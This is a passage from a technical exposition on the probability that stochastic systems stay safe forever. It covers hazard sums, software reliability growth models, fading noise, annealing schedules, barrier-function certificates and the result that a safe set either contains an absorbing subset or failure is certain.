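An unpowered walker with the same masses and leg lengths manages about 9.3 steps at 0.5 cm, even though it walks downhill and the powered one does not.

Looking ahead helps so much because it lets the controller respond to a shock before it takes effect. In the system of Cosner and colleagues, the next state is the action plus the shock, and it must stay between −1 and 1. If the controller chooses the best action without seeing the shock, about 32% of steps fail. A controller that saw each shock in advance and could choose any action between −2 and 2 would fail only when the shock exceeded 3 in magnitude, which happens 0.27% of the time. Failure would still be certain eventually, but the mean time to failure would be more than a hundred times as long.

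Byl and Tedrake could not test a longer lookahead on random terrain, because each further foothold would have multiplied the size of their grid by 19. Instead they used terrain that repeats every 7 metres and made it rougher until a controller given the full terrain could barely keep walking. A controller with only one step of lookahead also walked continuously on it. They attribute this to how quickly the walker's past stops affecting its motion, which limits the lasting effect of any single decision. The two controllers can't be ranked from this test, because both kept walking for as long as anyone could measure.

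On repeating terrain, survivors need not settle into a fixed distribution. A walker that falls into a cycle of footholds has several eigenvalues of nearly equal size, all just below one, spaced around a circle in the complex plane. The distribution of surviving walkers therefore keeps changing in step with the terrain for a very long time.

### Why a long safe record gives no warning

Once the survivors have reached the quasi-stationary distribution, their age doesn't help predict how much longer they will last. In the running example, a system that has survived 10,000 steps has an 86% chance of surviving the next 10,000, the same as a new one. After n steps without failure, we can conclude that the hazard is probably low, since a hazard above about 3/n would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, but we cannot conclude that it is zero.

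Champagnat and Villemonais prove that, under their two conditions, trajectories that survive for an extremely long time behave like a different Markov chain, the Q-process, which never fails. For the two-state system, the Q-process moves from calm to edge with probability 0.84% and from edge to calm with probability 59.9%, so it is at the edge 1.38% of the time. Someone who sees only the early part of a very long record therefore cannot tell whether it comes from the system that is certain to fail or from a permanently safe one with these probabilities.

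The state often shows danger only shortly before failure. In the running example, the state is typically about 2.6 from the centre one step before it leaves the safe set, and about 1.3 two steps before. An alarm that sounds whenever the state is at least 2.6 from the centre would sound on about 2.4% of all steps, or about 1,650 times for every failure, and would still miss about half of the failures.

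Ecologists have debated whether chance transitions give any earlier warning. They look for rising variance and autocorrelation (the similarity of successive measurements), which can show that the forces holding a system in place are weakening. John Drake suggested that these signals might also forecast transitions due to chance alone. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) tested this idea on simulated series. In the series selected for making a large excursion, both signals tended to rise just beforehand. But they also tended to rise before large excursions in a model with a single resting point, which has no other state to move to.

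The signals come from the excursion itself, because a series that moves quickly and steadily towards a distant limit has successive values that resemble each other and a larger spread than usual. Boettiger and Hastings note that the wait for an excursion to distance L grows like exp(L²/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise, while the duration of the excursion grows only like log(L/σ). A system may therefore stay within its limit for millions of steps and then cross it within a few. Finding a pattern before past failures doesn't show that the pattern predicts failure, because many similar movements end safely.

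Monitoring can detect a change in the system itself. If the controller in the running example wears out and the state keeps 70% of its value at each step instead of 50%, the long-run variance rises by 47% and the correlation between successive states rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Both changes are noticeable within a few hundred steps. The hazard becomes roughly twenty times as high, but the mean time to failure is still about 3,200 steps, which usually leaves time to repair the controller.

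## When declining hazard rates leave a chance of permanent safety (from 1964)

If engineers repair a system by removing the cause of every failure, it fails less and less often, and its hazard rate may tend to zero. The hazard rate may also tend to zero if the noise fades over time or vanishes at the state's resting point. By the product formula, the system has a chance of permanent safety only if the hazards of all future steps have a finite sum. In some of the best-known models of improvement, the hazard tends to zero but the sum is infinite.

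### Removing faults one by one

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failure records of machines under development on logarithmic paper and found nearly straight lines. In formula, the expected number of failures by time t was

M(t) = K tᵖ,

with p between 0 and 1, so failures became steadily rarer. Larry Crow later turned Duane's line into a probability model, a Poisson process, in which failures in separate periods are independent and the probability of no failure between times s and t is

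exp(−(M(t) − M(s))).

M(t) − M(s) takes the place of the summed hazards. A system has a positive chance of never failing after time s exactly when M stays below some finite limit. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, uses the same criterion to sort software failure models into finite-failure and infinite-failure categories.

Duane's power law belongs to the infinite category. Suppose a program has failed 20 times in 1,000 hours of testing, its failure rate is now one per 200 hours, and p is ¼. After a million hours the rate will have fallen to one per 36,000 hours. But tᵖ has no upper limit, so the program is certain to fail again no matter how long it has already run.

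Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto proposed a finite model in 1979:

M(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The expected number of failures approaches a as time passes, so the chance of never failing is exp(−a). John Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model of 1984, M(t) = g log(1 + t/t₀), again has an expected number of failures that grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain. Its failure rate eventually falls like g/t, the continuous version of the hazards 1/k, whose sum diverges.

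Under Goel and Okumoto's model, each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount on average, so the rate reaches zero when the faults run out. Under the logarithmic model, each repair lowers the rate by the same percentage, so the rate never reaches zero. *Interval Approach to Testing Software* (1994) describes an experimental comparison that ranked two models above all others for simplicity, capability and predictive validity, one in which failures eventually stop and one in which they never do.

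### Where the chance of never failing comes from

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, derives all three models from one picture. Each fault in a program has its own rate of causing failures. It stays hidden for an exponentially distributed time, and the programmers remove it when it first causes a failure. If the faults have rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

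M(t) = (1 − e^(−λ₁t)) + (1 − e^(−λ₂t)) + …

If a program runs forever, even one fault with a positive rate is certain to make it fail. Goel and Okumoto's model has a positive chance of permanent safety only because the number of faults is random. That number has a Poisson distribution with mean a, so it is zero with probability exp(−a). This probability is 37% when a = 1 and 90% when a = 0.1.

The hazard of a first failure falls because programs with many faults tend to fail early, which leaves mostly good ones among the survivors. Repairs cannot be the cause, since none take place before the first failure.

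Testing helps by removing faults from the program being tested. In the example of 20 failures in 1,000 hours, Goel and Okumoto's formula gives about 22.1 expected faults in total, of which 2.1 remain, so the chance of never failing again is about 12%. Another 1,000 hours of testing and repair would raise it to 81%, and 1,000 more to 98%. Under the power law and the logarithmic model, the chance stays at zero no matter how long testing lasts.

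The choice of model matters a great deal, and a failure record gives little help in making it. The four models in the table all fit the observed 20 failures in 1,000 hours and the current rate of one failure per 200 hours. The third belongs to a family introduced by Bev Littlewood, in which some faults cause failures far more often than others. This model's expected total number of faults is finite, about 72, and most of them are very rarely triggered.

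| Model | No failure in next 100 hours | Next 1,000 hours | Next 10,000 hours | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 62% | 2.3% | 0.000007% | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 62% | 3.1% | 0.0005% | 0 |
| Finite, very unequal faults | 62% | 3.4% | 0.002% | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Goel–Okumoto | 64% | 14% | 12% | 12% |

The Goel–Okumoto model differs visibly from the others even within the test period, with only about 5 of the 20 failures expected in the first 100 hours, against 11 for the power law. But the logarithmic model and the finite model with unequal faults differ by less than one expected failure throughout the 1,000 hours, far less than the random scatter of the counts, even though the logarithmic model predicts infinitely many further failures and the finite one about 52. Miller notes that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models when the data cover a finite interval, and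 that an infinite model may fit data from a finite one better than the true model does.

A failure record may also not be enough to distinguish models that give different chances of a first failure. In 1972 Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda assumed a fixed number of equal faults rather than a random number. If that number is at least one, an untested program is certain to fail, whereas Goel and Okumoto's formula gives it an exp(−a) chance of never failing. Miller proves that no single debugging run can distinguish the two models, because the failure times have the same distribution in both once the number of failures is known.

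Independent evidence about the faults themselves is more useful. In Nagel's experiments, the same program went through the same debugging process 50 times from the start, so each fault's rate could be estimated separately. Each rate was a fairly constant fraction of the next higher one. Miller shows that such a geometric pattern makes the overall failure rate fall like 1/t, as under the logarithmic model. A real program contains finitely many faults, so the pattern must end, but the last faults may take longer to appear than anyone will run the program.

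Estimates of the number of remaining faults are also unreliable. According to Lyu, the standard method for the Jelinski–Moranda model sometimes puts the total number of faults close to the number already found and sometimes puts it at infinity. Used to forecast permanent safety, the first estimate would give a probability near one and the second a probability of zero.

All these models also assume that repairs add no new faults and that the program's use does not change. Lyu notes that software can become less reliable after an incorrect modification or an abrupt change in use. Suppose a program starts with no faults, but each monthly update adds an average of 0.01 faults that users soon trigger. The program has about a 30% chance of lasting ten years without a failure and no chance of lasting forever, because the expected number of faults grows without limit.

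### Noise that fades

Fading noise can make hazards summable without any repair. To see how fast it has to fade, take a controller that resets the state to 0 before every shock, with fixed limits at ±L. If the variance of the shock at step k is s²/log k, the limits are (L/s)√(log k) standard deviations away, just as if the noise were constant and the limits widened. The test for widening limits therefore carries over. The hazard is about

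k^(−L²/(2s²)),

and the sum is finite exactly when

L > s√2.

| Variance of the shock at step k | Approximate hazard | Sum | Permanent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | constant | infinite | impossible |
| s²/log log k | (log k)^(−L²/(2s²)) | infinite | impossible |
| s²/log k, with L ≤ s√2 | k^(−L²/(2s²)) | infinite | impossible |
| s²/log k, with L > s√2 | k^(−L²/(2s²)) | finite | possible |
| s²/k | e^(−kL²/(2s²)) | finite | possible |

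The logarithm is the borderline case. Any positive power of k in the denominator is enough for a chance of permanent safety, whatever the values of L and s, while a double logarithm is never enough.

The noise needs to fade only slowly. In the running example, halving the state at each step gives it a variance 4/3 times that of the shocks, so with limits at ±5 the constant s has to be below 3.06. With s = 3, the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.14 at step 1,000, 0.81 at step one million and 0.66 at step one billion. The standard deviation falls by less than half between step 1,000 and step one billion, yet the system has a positive chance of never leaving its limits.

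The threshold of 3.06 for s also follows from V, the least noise effort that can drive the system out, which is 9.375 in the running example. With noise of variance s²/log k, the estimate exp(−V/e²) becomes k^(−V/s²), and its sum over k is finite if s² is below V, which means s is below √9.375 ≈ 3.06. This test also covers nonlinear systems, for which V may be the only quantity an engineer can compute.

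Noise fades in procedures that average, though it rarely fades by itself in a machine exposed to wind or traffic. If someone keeps measuring a fixed quantity with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the error of the average after k measurements has variance 1/k. The probabilities that this average is off by more than 2 add up to about 5.1% over all k, so the average has at least a 94.9% chance of staying within 2 of the true value forever, starting with the first measurement.

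### Cooling too fast

In optimisation, leaving a region can be the goal. Simulated annealing searches a vast number of arrangements for the one that minimises some quantity, such as the length of a route through many cities. It repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts every change that lowers the quantity, and accepts a change that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the programmer gradually lowers to zero. Accepting some increases lets the search leave valleys whose lowest point is not the lowest overall.

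If T stayed fixed, the search would leave every valley eventually, as Kramers's particle does, but it would also keep leaving the best one. Bruce Hajek determined in 1988, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, how slowly T has to fall. The depth of a valley is the smallest climb that leads from its lowest point to somewhere lower. Let d* be the depth of the deepest valley that does not contain an optimum, and let the temperature never rise and tend to zero. Under mild conditions on the proposed changes, the probability of being at an optimum tends to one exactly when

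exp(−d*/T(1)) + exp(−d*/T(2)) + exp(−d*/T(3)) + … = ∞.

Each term is roughly the probability of escaping from the deepest trap at that step, so the theorem requires an infinite sum of escape hazards. For the schedule

T(k) = c / log(1 + k),

the terms are (1 + k)^(−d*/c), and the condition becomes c ≥ d*. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and a search that falls into the trap has a positive chance of never leaving it.

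In the simplest valley, the search escapes at each step with probability exp(−d/T). If c = d, this hazard falls like 1/k, and the search is certain to escape eventually. If c = d/2, it falls like 1/k², and a search still in the valley at the second step has about a 50% chance of staying there forever.

Hajek's theorem gives convergence in probability, which corresponds to stagewise safety. At a late step the search is very likely to be at an optimum, but it need not stay there. If a neighbouring arrangement has a cost higher by Δ, where Δ is at most c, the probabilities of moving to it also sum to infinity, so the search keeps leaving that optimum, at ever longer intervals.

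Programmers seldom use the logarithmic schedule, because halving the temperature means squaring the number of steps. They often multiply T by a constant slightly below one at each step instead. The sum of the escape probabilities is then always finite, so the search may be trapped, but the risk can be small. In the simple valley with depth 5 and a starting temperature of 1, a factor of 0.999 gives about 1.15 expected escapes over all time and a 32% chance of never escaping. With a factor of 0.9999, cooling takes ten times as many steps, the expected number of escapes rises to 11.5, and the chance of never escaping falls to about 1 in 100,000. A safety engineer wants the state to stay in the valley, and so needs the noise to fade quickly.

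### Noise that dies out with the state

Noise can also fade because the state approaches a point where the noise has no effect. Cordiano and colleagues use this possibility to answer an objection to their optimal control problem. They look for the controller with the lowest cost among those that satisfy

P(the state is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − ε

over an infinite horizon. One might expect that only bounded noise allows such a controller to exist.

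Their reformulation uses a flag that equals 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at all others. The expected sum of the flags is the probability of ever leaving the safe set, so this sum must be at most ε. This form suits dynamic programming, the standard method for optimising decisions step by step, because a sum allows the risk of each step to be counted separately.

The expected flag at step k is the probability that the first exit happens at that step, which is the hazard rate multiplied by the probability of surviving until then. In the running example, these probabilities tend to zero exponentially, yet they add up to exactly 1 because an exit is certain. Their sum has to stay at or below ε, which shrinking alone does not guarantee.

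Cordiano and colleagues prove that this is possible for systems that are stable in the mean square. For such a system some controller achieves

E‖x(k)‖² ≤ c ρᵏ ‖x(0)‖²,

where c is a constant, ρ is below one and ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. Let D be the distance from the origin to the nearest unsafe state. Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, limits the probability of being unsafe at step k to cρᵏ‖x(0)‖²/D². Adding up the steps shows that the requirement holds if

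c‖x(0)‖² / (D²(1 − ρ)) ≤ ε.

This argument allows shocks of any size. Noise that scales with the state can satisfy the condition, and a similar argument covers additive noise whose variance decays. The condition does not replace the assumption of bounded noise, because some systems satisfy only one of the two.

For an example, change the running system so that the shock multiplies the state:

x(k+1) = (0.5 + 0.5 w(k)) x(k).

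The average of x² halves at each step, so c = 1 and ρ = ½, and with limits at ±5, D² = 25. From a starting state of 1, the risk is at most 1/(25 × ½) = 8%, so the system stays safe forever with at least 92% probability. The bound guarantees 99% only if the system starts within about 0.35 of the origin.

The bound is simple but loose. The average of x⁴ also shrinks here, by a factor of 0.625 per step, so Ville's inequality applies to x⁴ and shows that the risk is at most 1/5⁴, or 0.16%, when the system starts at 1. The difference between bounds is larger for additive noise that decays. If the running example starts at 0 and its shocks have standard deviation 0.9ᵏ, adding up Markov's inequality over all steps bounds the risk at 28%, while adding up the Gaussian probabilities bounds it at about two in a million. Markov's inequality uses only the variance, so it doesn't account for how thin the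 Gaussian tails are.

An engineer relying on such a result must be sure that nothing else disturbs the system. Errors in a motor's thrust may be proportional to the thrust, but a machine at rest is still subject to vibration and sensor noise. If the multiplicative example also receives additive Gaussian shocks of constant variance, however small, the state no longer settles at 0, so the hazard stops falling and an exit becomes certain again.

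### Hazards lowered by choice

A controller may be able to eliminate a hazard entirely. *Absorption in Time-Varying Markov Chains* (Yazıcıoğlu, 2020) studies systems that switch between finitely many modes, each with its own transition probabilities between finitely many states. In one example, either mode alone is certain to end in an absorbing state, which can stand for failure. The system has two working states, B and C, besides its initial state. It can fail only from C in the first mode and only from B in the second. A controller that uses the first mode in B and the second in C moves the system back and forth between the two and never lets it fail.

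That escape depends on every working state having a mode that poses no immediate danger and leads to no dangerous state. Yazıcıoğlu also proves that no switching can prevent absorption if every state has a path to the absorbing states that exists in all modes. Additive Gaussian noise always creates such a path out of a bounded safe set. With finitely many modes, the smallest probability along these paths is positive, so the hazard over a fixed number of steps has a positive minimum. The hazard could fall to zero only if there were infinitely many modes, with safer ones always available.

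Economists have examined whether a society could provide that supply by spending more on safety as it grows richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a constant threat of catastrophe from technology and find that long-run survival is possible if and only if the hazard accumulated over all time is finite. In their main model, a planner divides a growing income between consumption and safety, and the outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is above 1, the planner buys so much safety that the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and survival has a positive probability. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/t and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. With γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, their illustration gives about a 65% chance of permanent survival,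 provided the planner makes the best choice forever.

### When nobody knows the hazard

So far the hazards have been known numbers. An observer who does not know a system's hazard has to average over the possible values, and the average can fall even when the hazard itself is constant. Suppose that the hazard is some constant h and that every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The probability of surviving n steps is then the average of (1 − h)ⁿ over all h, which is

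1/(n + 1).

After n safe steps, the probability of an exit at the next step is 1/(n + 2). It falls as n grows because a longer safe record makes large values of h less plausible. A system that has been safe for a million steps has about a 50% chance of lasting another million. But hazards of 1/(n + 2) have an infinite sum, so the probability of permanent safety is still zero. It has to be zero because the observer is averaging over systems that are each certain to fail.

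Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model contains the continuous version of this calculation. When g = 1, the time to the first failure is distributed as if the program had a constant but unknown failure rate drawn from an exponential distribution. The probability of surviving to time t is then 1/(1 + t/t₀).

The answer changes if the observer gives some probability q to the hazard's being exactly zero. With the rest spread evenly as before, the probability of surviving n steps is

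q + (1 − q)/(n + 1),

which never drops below q. For a constant hazard, the probability of permanent safety always equals the probability that the hazard is exactly zero. Hazards that are merely very small contribute nothing, however much weight they carry.

A safe record raises the probability that the hazard is zero, but by how much depends on how the rest of the probability is spread over nonzero hazards. If q is 1% and the other 99% is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 10,000 safe steps raise the probability of a zero hazard to 99%. The rise is this large because an even spread gives almost no weight to hazards below 1 in 10,000, which are the ones that could explain such a record. If the observer instead spreads the 99% evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a billion to one, the same record raises the probability of a zero hazard only from 1% to 1.9%. The running example would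 produce such a record 86% of the time.

Lyu describes the Bayesian view that confidence in a program should increase as it runs without failure. This view is sound for a limited future, as the even chance of another million steps shows, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about all time.

If the running example's description is accurate, q must be zero, because the shocks never weaken. The only reason to set q above zero is doubt about the description, such as a suspicion that the shocks have a maximum size that the controller can contain.

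If the hazard can also change with time, even perfect knowledge of the past cannot show whether permanent safety is possible. Any finite number of past hazards has a finite sum, so whether the total is finite depends only on future steps. Suppose two systems both have a hazard of 1/k² at each step k from 2 to one million. After that, the first keeps the same formula, while the second has a hazard of 1/k. Every record of the first million steps is equally probable under both, so no statistical test on such records can tell them apart, but from the start the first has an even chance of permanent safety and the second has none.

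Testing many copies of a machine bounds the risk only over the period tested. If a thousand identical machines each complete a million steps without an exit, the risk of an exit in the first million steps is probably below 0.3% for machines of the same kind. Extending that bound to all later steps requires a reason why the hazard keeps falling, such as a proof that the noise shrinks to zero as the state does.

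## What verification can and cannot certify over an infinite horizon (1967–2026)

To prove safety over all time, engineers usually look for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties guarantee a minimum probability of staying safe forever. The profitable insurer has a very good certificate even though its noise is unbounded. But for a bounded safe set under persistent Gaussian noise, no valid certificate can guarantee a probability above zero. By a 2012 theorem, this is because the safe set contains no absorbing set.

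### A proof that covers all time

Harold Kushner set out the method in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*, and Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas applied it to safety verification in 2004. The engineer looks for a function v that meets three conditions:

- v(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- v(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x;
- from every safe state x, the expected value of v at the next step is at most v(x).

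A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Control engineers call a function v of the system's state a barrier function if v is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and is a supermartingale as the system runs. If v equals b at the starting state, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − b.

We can prove this by stopping the system at its first exit, so that v keeps the value it has there. The expected value of v then never rises, so it is at most b after N steps. Every trajectory that has left by then has a v of at least 1, and v is never negative, so its expected value is at least the probability of having left. That probability is therefore at most b for every N, and so is the probability of ever leaving. This is Ville's inequality in the form used in verification.

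The exponential function in the earlier proof about ruin is such a certificate. For the insurer with starting capital of 5 and yearly gains with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the function is exp(−2 × capital). It starts at e⁻¹⁰, so the insurer survives forever with at least 99.995% probability.

Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proved that if the noise has the same distribution at every step, a certificate with value b at the starting state exists exactly when the probability of staying safe forever from that state is at least 1 − b. The probability of ever leaving the safe set, as a function of the starting state, is always a valid certificate. It equals 1 at unsafe states, and at safe states its expected value after one step equals its current value.

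In the running example that function is 1 everywhere, because an exit is certain from every start, so no certificate can have b below 1. A direct argument shows where every attempt breaks down. Let m be the largest number that v never falls below on the safe set. From any safe state, the next state is unsafe with a probability of at least ε = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and v is at least 1 there. Otherwise v is at least m, so its expected next value is at least

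(1 − ε)m + ε = m + ε(1 − m).

By the third condition, v(x) is at least this large at every safe x. If m were below 1, v would never fall below a number larger than m, which contradicts the choice of m. This holds whether v is a polynomial or a neural network. A program that reports a certificate with b below 1 for such a system has made a numerical error or checked the third condition at too few states.

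Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, attribute to Kushner the result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. Strictly, the constant function 1 always meets the three conditions, but it guarantees nothing. The result also assumes that the system keeps running. Suppose the running example starts at 4 and an operator switches it off as soon as the state is within 1 of the centre, which makes that region an absorbing set. The chance of leaving the safe set first is then only about 0.15%, and this chance, as a function of the starting state, is a valid certificate.

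A reach-avoid requirement is that a system reach a target without entering an unsafe state. Xue gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this requirement when the system almost surely either reaches the target or leaves the safe set. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) continues this work and notes that necessary conditions for stochastic systems are still comparatively little studied.

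### Letting the certificate rise

When no certificate exists for all time, engineers relax the third condition and let the expected value of v rise by up to a constant c per step. The proof hardly changes. After N steps the expected value of the stopped v is at most b + cN, so

P(τ ≤ N) ≤ b + cN.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the horizon. In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025), Xue, Ong and colleagues trace this relaxation to Kushner and to 2012 work by Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake.

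The bound always runs out by the mean exit time. Since v starts at b, gains at most c per step on average and is at least 1 at the exit, the mean exit time must be at least (1 − b)/c, and that is exactly the horizon at which b + cN reaches 100%. In the running example this limit is about 67,800 steps from the state 0. One certificate attains it. If T(x) is the mean exit time from x, the function

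v(x) = 1 − T(x)/T(0)

is 0 at the centre and 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value rises by exactly 1/T(0) per step.

Simple functions give much weaker guarantees. The function x²/25 rises by 0.04 per step at the centre, so it guarantees nothing after 25 steps. The function exp(0.33(x² − 25)) rises by at most 0.000226 per step, which guarantees a 77% probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps. The true probability is 98.5%.

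Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use a condition that depends on the current value of v:

expected next value ≤ v(x)/α + β, with α > 1.

If αβ ≤ α − 1, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least

(1 − b)(1 − β)ᴺ.

This guarantee shrinks by a constant factor per step, as the true survival probability does in the long run. The factor 1 − β can't exceed the survival factor ρ, or the guarantee would eventually exceed the true probability. In the long run P(τ > n) is about C(x)ρⁿ, where C(x) depends on the starting state x. The function v(x) = 1 − C(x)/C(0) meets the condition with β = 1 − ρ, so 1 − β can equal ρ. The table shows the best guarantee each method can give for the running example from the state 0.

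| Steps | True survival probability | Best guarantee with a constant rise | Best guarantee of Santoyo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 23% | none | 23% |

In practice nobody knows T(x) or C(x) exactly, so the guarantees are weaker. Programs usually search among polynomials. To ensure that an expression is never negative, they require it to be a sum of squares, which turns the search into a convex optimisation problem.

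The same kind of function can also prove that a system will fail. If the expected value of v rises by at least β per step while the system is safe, and v can never exceed M, the system stays safe for at most (M − b)/β steps on average. Xue, Ong and colleagues derive upper bounds on the probability of surviving N steps without assuming the ceiling M, which a polynomial cannot have on an unbounded range.

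### Either an absorbing set or certain failure

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, settled when permanent safety is possible at all. Their theorem makes two assumptions about a Markov chain whose rule does not change with time. The safe set must be compact, which in ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its edge. The transition probabilities must also be continuous, so that a small change in the present state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly. Then exactly one of two things is true:

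- The safe set contains an absorbing subset, and from any state in that subset the system stays safe forever with probability one.
- The safe set contains no absorbing subset, and the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. There are then a number of steps m and a number ρ below one such that, from every start, P(τ > n) ≤ ρ^⌊n/m⌋.

The best starting state therefore has a permanent-safety probability of either one or zero.

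In the proof, Aₙ is the set of states from which the system stays safe for n steps with probability one. A₀ is the whole safe set, and a safe state belongs to Aₙ₊₁ if its next state is in Aₙ with probability one. The sets can only shrink as n grows.

The states that belong to every Aₙ form an absorbing set, because from any of them the next state is also in every Aₙ with probability one. Any other absorbing subset of the safe set also lies inside every Aₙ, so this one is the largest.

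Suppose that it is empty. Because the transition probabilities are continuous and the safe set is compact, each Aₙ is compact. Nested non-empty compact sets must have a point in common, and these have none, so some Aₘ is empty. The probability of staying safe for m steps is therefore below one from every state. By continuity and compactness again, some state attains the highest of these probabilities, ρ, so ρ is below one and the m-step survival probabilities cannot approach one along any sequence of states. Every further m steps multiply the survival probability by at most ρ, which gives the geometric decay.

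One can carry out this procedure by hand for the running example with its noise cut off at 3. The next state is certain to be safe if half the present distance from 0, plus 3, is at most 5, so A₁ is the interval from −4 to 4. The next state is certain to land in A₁ if the present state is within 2 of 0, so A₂ runs from −2 to 2. No state is certain to land in A₂, because the noise alone can move the state by 3, so A₃ is empty and failure is certain. With the noise cut off at 2.5, A₁ is the whole safe set, so the safe set is absorbing. With the full Gaussian noise, A₁ is already empty, so m is 1 and the theorem's bound is the one from the fixed-hazard argument.

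The theorem's decay rate can be much slower than the true one. One example is a walk that moves one unit left or right with each coin toss and is safe up to 10 units from its start. A₁₀ contains only the start, and A₁₁ is empty. From the start, the chance of leaving the safe range within 11 steps is 1 in 1,024. The bound therefore allows half of all walks to last about 7,800 steps, although the average is 121.

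Permanent safety can survive without an absorbing subset when one of the assumptions fails. The insurer's safe set has no absorbing subset, since a bad enough year can ruin the company from any level of capital, but it is unbounded and so not compact. If the noise fades or the limits widen, the rule changes with time, which breaks another assumption. Tkachev and Abate also break the continuity assumption, using a system whose noise vanishes at 0. They change the rule only at 0, so that the state jumps out of the safe set from there. This leaves no absorbing subset, but nearby states can keep their chance of permanent safety because they approach 0 without ever reaching it.

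An absorbing subset helps only the trajectories that start in it or reach it. If the subset is a single point where the noise vanishes, trajectories that start anywhere else may still be certain to fail.

The theorem also explains a trap in computing these probabilities. Let u(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x. It satisfies

u(x) = expected value of u at the next state

for safe x, with u equal to 0 at unsafe states. The function that is 0 everywhere solves this equation for any system. If there is no absorbing subset, it is the only bounded solution and the right one. If there is an absorbing subset, the equation has infinitely many solutions, and the true probability is the largest one that never exceeds 1. A program that starts from the guess 1 and applies the equation repeatedly comes down towards the true values, while one that starts from the guess 0 stays at 0.

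### An arbitrarily small error in the model

Tkachev and Abate give an example that shows a limit on what an approximate model can prove. They take a system that can stay safe forever and change its rule so that the next state follows the old rule with probability 1 − δ and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution that puts some weight on unsafe states. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the expected next value under the two rules differs by at most 2δ. But the new system has at least a fixed positive chance of becoming unsafe at every step, so it is certain to exit eventually. For any δ > 0, the best infinite-horizon safety probability therefore drops from one to zero.

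For instance, the running example with its noise cut off at 2.5 never leaves the safe set. Suppose that once in a billion steps, on average, something throws the state to 10. The system still lasts a million steps with probability 99.9%, and no test of ordinary length would reveal the change. But the probability that it stays safe forever is now zero.

This matters because most software for these calculations replaces the true system with an approximate one, usually by dividing the state space into a grid. The error after N steps is at most N times the error per step. A fine enough grid can therefore give any desired accuracy over a fixed horizon, but the bound grows without limit as N increases, so it guarantees no accuracy over an infinite horizon.

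The conclusion that failure is certain can tolerate small errors in the model, but the conclusion that permanent safety is possible has no such margin. Suppose that in the model no start survives m steps with a probability above ρ, and that the true probability of any event at the next step differs from the model's by at most η. The m-step survival probabilities then differ by at most mη. If ρ + mη is below one, no start in the true system survives m steps with a probability above ρ + mη, so failure is certain there too. In the running example, the best start survives 1,000 steps with a probability of 98.5%, so failure remains certain for any error below about 1.5 in 100,000 per step. Tkachev and Abate likewise find that a program using an approximate model can confirm that a safe set has no absorbing subset, but can't confirm that it has one.

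If engineers fit a model only to measurements, a negligible change to the fitted model can remove every absorbing subset. Any claim of permanent safety therefore depends on knowledge of the system's structure that measurements alone don't supply.

Measurements do little to settle whether the running example is safe forever once its limits are widened to ±10. If the Gaussian noise is cut off at 5, a state starting at the edge can reach at most 5 + 5 = 10, so the system is safe forever. If the noise is not cut off, the state is certain to leave the limits eventually, after about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps on average. The two kinds of noise differ only in shocks beyond 5, and an engineer who records 100,000 shocks from the uncut noise has a 94% chance of seeing none that large.

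### Permanent safety from samples

Wu and colleagues use data only for the finite part of the problem. They assume that the shocks lie in a known bounded range and that shocks close to any value in that range have positive probability. The probabilities may be unknown.

Their proof that permanent safety then requires a robust invariant set starts from p, the highest permanent-safety probability that any start achieves, which is assumed to be positive. If a state achieves p, the average permanent-safety probability over its possible next states must also be p. Since no state has more than p, the next state also achieves p with probability one. The states that achieve p therefore form an absorbing set, and since they are all safe, p must be one. If some shock in the range could push a state out of this set, all sufficiently similar shocks would too, because the set includes its edge and the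 next state depends continuously on the shock. Together these shocks have positive probability, which contradicts the fact that the set is absorbing. Hence no shock in the range can push the state out.

The certification has two stages. The first computes a robust invariant set S from the dynamics and the range of the shocks, without any samples. The second shows that the system probably reaches S from a larger region without leaving the safe set on the way. For this, Wu and colleagues look for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and grows by a factor γ above 1 at every step until the state reaches S. If h is at most H on the rest of the safe set, a system that starts with the value h₀ reaches S in at most

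K = ⌊log(H/h₀)/log γ⌋ + 1

steps.

Requiring h to grow for every shock in the range is often too strict, so they require it only for M sampled shocks, where

M ≥ (2/ε)(m + ln(1/δ)).

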